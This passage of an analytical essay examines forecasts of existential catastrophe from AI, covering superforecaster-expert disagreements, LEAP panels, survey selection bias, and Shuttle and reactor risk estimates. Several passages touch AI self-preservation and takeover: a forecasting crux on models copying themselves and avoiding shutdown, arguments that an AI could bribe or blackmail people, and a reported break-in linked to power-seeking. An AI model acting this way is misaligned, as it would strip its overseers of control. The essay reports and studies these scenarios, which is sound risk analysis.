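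Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100, most of which would resolve by 2030. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. The team chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

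| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower estimate than every member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But the sceptics had not persuaded three of those six, who said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out.

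Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The two groups produced similar lists when asked for the best arguments on each side. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed one exception. The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. If the sceptics' estimates were low only because they hadn't studied the subject, 80 hours should have raised them by more than 0.02 percentage points. However, the team had chosen sceptics who were still below 1% after four months of debate in the tournament. Superforecasters who could be persuaded by learning a missing fact, like McCluskey's teammate who didn't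 know about Pearl's work on causation, may already have raised their estimates too far to qualify. The study is therefore good evidence that firm sceptics can know the arguments and still reject them, but weaker evidence about superforecasters in general.

### The questions that mattered most

The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

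Rosenberg and colleagues measured a crux by how much it would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant on average. For the METR question, the typical pair was a sceptic who put existential catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds the abilities, the gap grows to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2. The sceptic gave a yes a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%, which the team combined into about 22%:

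expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The answer would therefore reduce the disagreement by about one point, or 5%. Even that reduction depends on the sceptic being partly right about what METR will find. Under the concerned participant's own forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because it would be inconsistent for anyone to expect new evidence to lower their own estimate on average.

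Three other popular topics made no difference to the median person on either side: whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release, and whether AI would divide the political parties. The team asked about the cruxes one at a time, so nobody knows how much several would explain together.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if the tournament's superforecasters raised their median for AI extinction to at least 5%. The concerned group would drop from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in that case. Participants probably expected to be persuaded by whatever persuaded people they trusted, rather than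 to follow them blindly. The groups seem to differ more in what they count as good reasoning than in what they know.

Events since 2023 bear on two of the other questions. One was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, and the proofs of 2026 very probably mean the answer is yes. By their own forecasts, a yes should leave the sceptics' median at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%, both almost unchanged. The other question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour, a term that covered hacking. The Hugging Face break-in fits the behaviour described, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training, which is not the same as disabling a model. Even a clear yes would raise the sceptics' median only to 0.2%.

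These conditional forecasts are unstable. Concerned participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if there were two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median was 37% when they had ten minutes and 17% when they had an hour, which is below their starting estimate. Some may have decided that early disasters would force governments to act. People can also be wrong about what will change their forecasts. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to theirs, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of political attention.

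### How hard it is to defeat humanity

A separate survey in the same project shows more precisely where the two sides disagree. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 88% | 90% |
| It exists but is not widely used, and causes no extinction | 4% | 20.4% |
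| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |

The groups agreed that powerful AI was likely and disagreed most about whether it would kill people intentionally. The concerned group's median estimate was 600 times the sceptics' for intentional extinction by AI, but only 17 times theirs for extinction caused by human misuse. The sceptics gave the higher estimate for misuse that makes life much worse. They could easily imagine people doing harm with AI but doubted that AI would develop goals of its own that required killing everyone.

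The difficulty of killing people in remote places, which many sceptics stressed, explains only a small part of the gap. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median for the death of 60% of humanity gives 63% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 32) and 12% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 1). Compared with the sceptics, the concerned group therefore thought such a disaster was 32 times as likely to happen and, if it did, about five times as likely to lead to existential catastrophe. These conditional figures are rough, partly because civilisation could collapse without 60% of people dying within five years.

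The sceptics thought an AI would need robots, and time to be built into the economy, before it could overpower anyone. They also expected people to notice the danger and respond, and some thought that other AI systems with a stake in the existing order would help contain a hostile one. The concerned group replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into helping it, or work through computer systems alone. One sceptic compared humans to cockroaches, which people have never tried to exterminate completely. But people have wiped out many large mammals without trying to, and the concerned group feared that AI could be as indifferent to humans.

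The two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming, but they also disagreed about how quickly. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Both groups were asked when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

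### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups nearly agreed on the chance of extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being over a thousand years, putting it at 40% and 30%. Their forecasts for each period show whether the wider range of harms or the longer deadline narrowed the gap more.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
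| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate answers needn't add up to 100%, and the sceptics' don't.)

For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 167 times the sceptics'. Including lesser harms cuts the ratio to 4.6, and also extending the deadline to 3023 cuts it to 1.3, so the wider range of harms accounts for most of the narrowing. The sceptics were far from confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected the harm to be less final and to come later.

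Timing affects what a government should do now. If most of the danger lies after 2200, later generations will know more about how to deal with it, and research on today's models may be useless to them. The concerned group's forecasts leave only a few decades to prepare. Still, many sceptics found their own estimates alarming. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. That is true for a government that sets a fixed limit on tolerable risk, but not for one that weighs costs against benefits.

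### Who has to prove what

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that humans will die out within 77 years after surviving for hundreds of thousands, while for the concerned group, it was that humans will go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend on whether a forecaster lists the steps to extinction or the requirements for survival. A sceptic lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out. Four steps with a 30% chance each give a risk of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A concerned participant lists what must go right for humanity to survive. Four requirements with an 80% chance each give a 41% chance of survival (0.8⁴), or a 59% risk of extinction.

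These invented figures treat the steps as independent, but they are probably linked. An AI clever enough to escape control would also be better at the later steps, and a government competent enough to meet one requirement would probably meet the others. If the steps always happen together or not at all, the sceptic's risk becomes 30% and the concerned participant's becomes 20%. Treating a long list of steps as independent can therefore push estimates towards either extreme, so both sides should explain how far their steps depend on one another.

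Readers of the Institute's summary argued over who had the burden of proof. One thought it fell on the concerned group, because nobody has ever built superintelligent AI or a technology capable of killing everyone. That would also explain the group's long theoretical arguments, since people who predict something unprecedented can't cite precedents. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters strongly suggests an argument is bad.

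That reply is a reasonable argument against an estimate of 25%, but a much weaker one for 0.1%. Humans have never lived beside a more capable species, so history can't show that doing so is safe 99.9% of the time. Distrusting all long arguments gives a forecaster a reason to be uncertain, rather than a reason to give an estimate as confident as 0.1%.

### LEAP's panel

The adversarial collaboration involved only 22 people, whom the team had chosen because they disagreed. LEAP is larger, and the Forecasting Research Institute team recruited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, rather than choosing people for their views on AI risk. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts: 97 from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Another 58 respondents were superforecasters, most of whom had qualified through the IARPA contest.

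So "expert" in LEAP doesn't mean AI researcher or AI risk specialist, and fewer than a quarter of those who answered that round were computer scientists. The median expert spends about 44 minutes on each survey. Participants explain their forecasts and, on many questions, give a range. In the first three rounds, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Because experts disagree this much, knowing that someone is an expert is a poor guide to what they will predict.

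### Agreement about progress

In the 2025 rounds, superforecasters and experts mostly made similar forecasts. Where they differed, experts usually expected more progress, but this difference had nearly disappeared by spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver.

| Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
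|---|---|---|
| Electricity (level 8) | 35% | 34% |
| Agriculture (level 9) | 24% | 23% |
| The rise of humans (level 10) | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. The superforecasters now expected slightly earlier dates than the experts did for human-level AI and eight-hour software tasks.

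Superforecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in the tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in 2022 gave a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour, or transform the economy as deeply, by 2070. In 2026, they gave an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and, if it comes, an even chance that it comes by 2047. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2047. Part of the rise comes from an easier definition in 2026, which leaves out physical work.

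Forecasters can also agree on a number for different reasons. In late 2025 the two groups gave similar forecasts for data centre capacity by 2030, at 86 and 92 gigawatts. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that some forecasters saw the construction boom as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn the money back. People with these different views could make similar forecasts for 2030 but very different ones for 2060.

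### The 2026 forecasts of catastrophe

Faster expected progress should have raised the superforecasters' estimates of risk. Their closing-survey medians for AI extinction, 0.225% overall and 1% if transformative AI arrived by 2070, give a rough idea of how much. With a 13% chance of that arrival, they imply a risk of about 0.11% if it doesn't arrive. Suppose superforecasters now think the arrival 60% likely and have changed nothing else:

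0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%

The superforecasters' estimate is nearly three times their earlier one, but still a third of the 2% that AI experts gave in the same survey. On these figures, superforecasters would still disagree with experts about extinction even if they changed their minds about progress.

In its May and June 2026 round, LEAP asked directly about AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold. These are the experts' medians for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030.

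| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates in the slow row are close to those superforecasters gave in 2022 (0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100), and the estimates in the rapid row are close to those AI experts gave then (5% and 12%). One panel can come near both groups' old estimates by changing only its assumption about speed, which suggests that the groups may have disagreed largely about how fast AI would progress. The 2023 sceptics' forecasts are evidence against that, because they thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100 and still put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

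Superforecasters' median estimates of catastrophe risk under slow and rapid AI progress would help settle the matter, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, about 2% and 10%. If the superforecasters' medians were about the same, the two groups would now agree about the danger as well as the pace. If they were 0.5% and 2%, the experts' estimates would still be four or five times higher, and different expectations about the speed of progress could not explain the gap.

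The experts' 10% does not show a fall from the 12% of 2022, because the two groups and their tasks differed. The tournament's 30 AI experts included no economists recruited for their economics, and they forecast without being told how fast AI would progress. LEAP's two figures can't easily be combined into one unconditional estimate, because its experts forecast how panellists would describe progress, not the probability of each scenario. In 2025 they expected, on average, 28% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been slow and 23% to say it had been rapid. The Institute first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If the shares are treated as probabilities anyway, and the risk under moderate progress is assumed to be between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe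 by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%.

Superforecasters and experts agree fairly well on smaller consequences. Both give even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Both also think that if AI causes a disaster by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Somewhat more superforecasters (70%) than experts (58%) expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be good.

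If superforecasters still give much lower estimates of catastrophe than experts, the two groups must disagree mainly about whether human-level AI, once it arrives, would turn against people and whether people could stop it. Nobody in either group has a scored forecasting record on either question.

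## Who becomes an expert and who answers surveys

Neither superforecasters nor experts have a scored record on whether AI would turn against people, so it matters how people came to be in each group. People choose a field, organisers decide whom to invite, and some invitees never reply. If opinions about AI affect any of these steps, a published median can differ from what well-informed people in general believe, even if every respondent is honest.

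### Choosing a career

People who think AI may end humanity have a much stronger reason to work on preventing it than people who think the danger is imaginary. Those who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer have a reason to build it, while those who expect a disaster may look for other work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that career choice could bias AI researchers towards low estimates. AI risk specialists' estimates could therefore be too high, and AI developers' too low, even if nobody reasoned badly. This sorting is incomplete because some worried people join AI companies to make the technology safer.

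An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A thousand students have a first impression of the risk from AI but have not studied it. The more worried a student is, the more likely they are to become a risk specialist and the less likely to become a developer.

| First impression of the risk | Students | Become AI risk specialists | Become AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 120 |
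| 5% | 300 | 15 | 45 |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Average estimate | 5.1% | 21% | 2.9% |

The specialists' average is already seven times the developers' before anyone has learned anything. The two biases don't cancel out, because the midpoint of the two averages is 12%, more than twice the average for all the students.

Philosophy has a similar puzzle. Philosophers who specialise in religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. Perhaps they know the arguments best and the arguments are good, or perhaps believers are more likely to take up the subject. Selection alone could produce this pattern. If one philosophy student in ten believed in God, and believers were 20 times as likely as other students to specialise in religion, about 69% of the specialists would be believers even if no argument had changed anyone's mind. An atheist will therefore want to know what the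 specialists believed before they started, and a sceptic about AI risk can ask the same about AI risk specialists.

Selection weakens agreement as evidence. By Goldman's test, if the field would fill up with worried people whether the risk is high or low, their worry should hardly change a listener's mind. But selection doesn't show that a belief is false. Most people who study earthquakes probably thought earthquakes were dangerous before they began, and they were right. Selection also doesn't make the specialists' arguments better or worse, and any changes of mind after they entered the field still count as evidence.

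### Does knowledge lead to concern?

In the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals are. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

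Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and a survey that questions everyone once can't show whether the worry or the reading came first.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak in any case. It was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A handful of respondents could have produced most of this correlation. At most ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study, and they were much less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. If they also rated their familiarity about two points higher on the five-point scale, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference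 to anyone else's opinion.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to find out whether knowledge causes concern. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Field found no clear sign that the warnings raised concern more than the article did. But only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for the months of study a specialist puts in.

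The large survey of AI researchers shows a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. They warn that people may think about the subject a lot because it worries them.

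The Harvard event of March 2026 provides some evidence for both explanations. It was a talk and discussion based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 people gave estimates before and after it. The median estimate beforehand was about 50%, and people who knew little about the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Many of the newcomers must therefore have been worried before they had studied the subject, as one would expect of people who chose to attend an event about a book with that title.

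The talk then raised the median to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. So exposure to the arguments can increase concern among newcomers. But the speaker, Nate Soares, who also co-wrote the paper about the event, was arguing for one side, and a talk by a sceptic might have lowered the same people's estimates. The moderator did raise counterarguments, which may be why the two experts lowered theirs.

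The evidence about developers is just as ambiguous. In the researcher survey, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. Long experience may make people less worried, or people who became worried may have left. Respondents from industry and from universities had the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, so companies don't seem to attract unusually calm researchers. But that comparison can't detect a bias shared by everyone who chose to work on AI. To detect one, someone would have to ask students for their estimates before they chose a career and then record which careers they chose.

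### Who gets an invitation

A survey taken at a meeting of AI risk specialists reflects both who chose that career and whom the organisers invited. In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The lowest published answer matched the median AI researcher's answer in 2023, although the researchers' question had no deadline.

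A critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing one cluster of views and had given them essays by prominent members of that cluster. The organisers then polled them and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards those views, but replied that many had thought about the questions long before the event. The dispute was mainly about the guests' advice on where to spend money, but the objection applies at least as strongly to their estimates of risk, because a person who put the risk at 0.1% would have little reason to become a leader in this field or attend its summit. The 25% figure shows how worried such leaders are, but not whether an impartial person who studied the same evidence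 would be equally worried.

An older survey shows how much the choice of whom to invite can affect the results. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. One question asked people to assume that machines would eventually do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to say how likely it was that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe.

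| Group invited | Replies | Response rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

The highest group average is four times the lowest. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so people in those groups knew who was asking and replied far more often. They received 199 of the 549 invitations but supplied 115 of the 170 answers. The overall average was 18%, but it would have been about 12% if each group had been weighted by the number of people invited.

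### Who joined the tournament and who left

The organisers of the 2022 tournament approached institutions and also advertised for experts on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. This ruled out applicants without relevant knowledge, but experts who thought the subject was a waste of time would not have applied.

The experts who took part had much closer ties than the superforecasters to the community that worries most about existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. People with such ties may give higher estimates, as they did at Samotsvety. But nobody has published the tournament experts'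 median without those who had attended a meetup, so we can't say how much of the gap these ties explain.

The tournament's specialists in nuclear weapons and biology didn't choose their careers because of AI, so their forecasts allow a rough check. Grace and colleagues list each group's median probability of extinction from AI by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval for the median.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
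|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

People who study existential risk for a living gave the highest estimate, as the selection theory predicts, but the intervals for the three expert groups overlap, so their order could be due to chance. The nuclear and biological experts gave five times the superforecasters' estimate. They can't have done so because fear of AI led them into their fields, but a general fear of catastrophe may have, or they may have picked up the AI experts' views through a shared social network.

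People also left during the tournament, reportedly 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will end humanity, because spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for an academic. This is a guess, and many of the experts who left may just have been busy. The AI experts' median was also higher when they first forecast alone (about 6%) than at the end (3%). If the first figure includes the people who later left, their departure didn't create the gap with the superforecasters.

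Sceptics also dropped out. One participant who asked to withdraw recalled that it was tedious to reword the same general doubt about existential risk for question after question. If many sceptical superforecasters withdrew, the published superforecaster median is too high, and the real gap between the two groups is wider than the published one.

### Testing the survey of AI researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers avoids most of the problems of choosing whom to invite. Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and found addresses for 92% of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. A critic could still argue that worried researchers were more likely to reply, which would make the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment too high.

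The survey responses alone can't show whether the people who replied hold different views from those who didn't. About 15% of the researchers replied, and 38% of those gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. If none of the people who didn't reply would have said so, the true share among all the researchers is about 6% (0.15 × 38%). If all of them would have, it is about 91%. The true median could be anything, since far more than half the answers are missing.

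It is more useful to ask how strong the response bias would have to be to change the survey's conclusions. About 40% of respondents to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* gave an outcome like extinction at least a 10% chance. In a comment on the survey, Paul Christiano considered the case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. In that case, only about 20% of all researchers would hold that view.

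The median is more sensitive to who replies. About 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If they were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers, they would make up slightly less than half of all researchers, and the true median would be a little under 5%. Differences of that size between groups are common. When Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and hadn't replied, industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had replied as among those who hadn't, and women only 66% as common. Neither difference would change the median much, because industry researchers had the same median as academics and only about one researcher in ten was a woman. Researchers in Asia also replied less often than average, and people who had studied there gave a higher median of 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia probably lowered the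 estimate.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives three main reasons to think that opinion had little influence on who replied. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, which should have attracted people with no interest in risk. However, it also named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious researcher could have worked out what the survey would ask. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen up to three pages of questions, the third of which mentioned human extinction. Even if all of them left because of that mention, they are few compared with the 2,778 who responded.

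In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and those who saw a question nearly always answered it. AI Impacts works out the worst case, in which the least worried 5% left before the end and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question about extinction. The true median among everyone who started would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished, although its medians were the same.

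There is convincing evidence against the claim that committed worriers produced the 5% median. The best evidence is still that the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought about these effects a great deal.

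Survey answers leave out people who refused because they found the subject absurd. Researchers who have hardly thought about superhuman machines but answer anyway may differ from those who have hardly thought about them because the idea seems ridiculous, and who don't reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". When they pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, only three answered. Those three mostly expected human-level machines sooner than the average respondent did, but they are too few to show what the others thought.

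Suppose some of the researchers who didn't reply are firm sceptics who would all have answered 0%, and the rest resemble the people who did reply. The median answer to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes would then stay at 5% until the sceptics made up about 16% of those who didn't reply. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why, and 12 did. Two of them said they didn't want to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Two out of 12 is 17%, about the share at which the median would start to change, but a sample of 12 is too small to distinguish 5% from 40%.

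If the median is too high, it is probably not by much. The middle half of the answers to the main extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, most likely from 1% to 20%. If so, three-quarters of respondents said 1% or more. The true median could be below 1% only if people with those views were more than three times as likely to reply as everyone else. Nothing in the comparison of people who replied with people who didn't suggests a bias that large. A 2019 survey by another team provides a partial check. It went to 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and the 524 who replied gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%.

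The typical AI researcher probably did put the risk at a few per cent, which is good evidence against the idea that only a small, self-selected group takes it seriously. AI Impacts reasonably argues that someone who privately believed the risk was one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, so the 5% is probably not a careless way of writing a tiny number. But these answers came from people who had hardly considered the danger, so a policymaker who consults AI researchers for their expertise has little reason to prefer their first impressions to a superforecaster's considered estimate.

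## What insiders said about earlier dangerous technologies

Surveys show what people who work on AI believe, but not whether insiders tend to be right. Older technologies offer some evidence, because the government and company insiders who built or ran them estimated the dangers, and the outcomes are now known.

### Managers and engineers on the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

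NASA eventually lost two of 135 shuttle flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the managers were.

Feynman spoke to the engineers after the accident, so hindsight may have helped them. But one estimate came from records that anyone could have checked before it. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that boosted the shuttle. Feynman thought great care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100 per rocket, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Of the 270 boosters used on the shuttle's flights, one destroyed its vehicle, a rate between those limits. Ullian had looked for similar past cases, as a superforecaster would. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the shuttle carried people, which they said made its chance of success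 "necessarily very close to 1.0".

The managers also treated earlier successful flights as proof of safety. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster a third of the way through. Officials said this left "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. He suggested that the managers either exaggerated to keep government money coming or believed what they said because they hardly communicated with their engineers. A policymaker could have preferred the engineers' number without knowing which explanation was correct.

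But the engineers did not all agree. Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which are separate from the boosters. The last column below shows the chance, under each estimate, that NASA would complete 135 flights without losing a shuttle to an engine failure.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per flight | Chance of no loss in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
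| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The main engines never destroyed a shuttle, so the independent engineer was probably too pessimistic, unless later improvements to the engines explain the good record. That record is only about 1.5 times as likely under Rocketdyne's figure as under Marshall's, which is too small a difference to settle their disagreement. A policymaker advised to trust the engineers would have been left with two figures that differed by a factor of 33.

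Feynman thought much better of the group that wrote the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each program as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. He saw no sign that standards had gradually slipped there, as they had elsewhere. So insiders' judgements were not equally reliable across NASA, and they were most reliable where some people had the job of proving their colleagues wrong.

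### How often reactors melt down

The first estimates of nuclear power's risks were made with little experience to base them on. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts in 1957 to estimate the chance of a worst-case accident at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

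The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, was a much more thorough attempt. Sixty people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They started from a fault such as a burst pipe and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They then used data on pumps, valves and human mistakes to estimate how often each system would fail. By combining these results, they estimated a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year that a reactor's fuel would overheat and melt.

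American commercial reactors of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years by then, without a meltdown. That record alone could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one meltdown per 67 reactor-years. Nearly all the evidence for the lower figure therefore came from the team's analysis. Anyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe today by multiplying the chances of several steps also relies mostly on analysis, but has no data on how often the parts fail.

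*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core-melt accidents in the 14,766 reactor-years that the world's power reactors had run by the end of 2011: Dumfries in Scotland, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, or 5.4 times the 1975 estimate of one per 20,000. The 95% interval runs from one per 13,548 to one per 1,442, so even its low end is about 1.5 times the estimate. If the true rate had been one per 20,000 at every reactor, the chance of four or more accidents would have been 0.7%.

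This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, which had studied only American water-cooled reactors. The reactors at Dumfries and Chernobyl had other designs. The United States had one meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years. If the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 17%. The American record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't prove it.

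The observed rate also depends on what counts as an accident:

- Rose and Sweeting treated Fukushima's three melted reactors as one accident, because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them all. Counting them separately gives 1 in 2,500.
- Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a rate of 1 in 1,900 from ten core melts, but many of these were in experimental reactors and most came early in the industry's history. Reactors have since become safer.
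- The industry's own body, in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, which is about 1 in 10,000.

### What the reactor analysts missed

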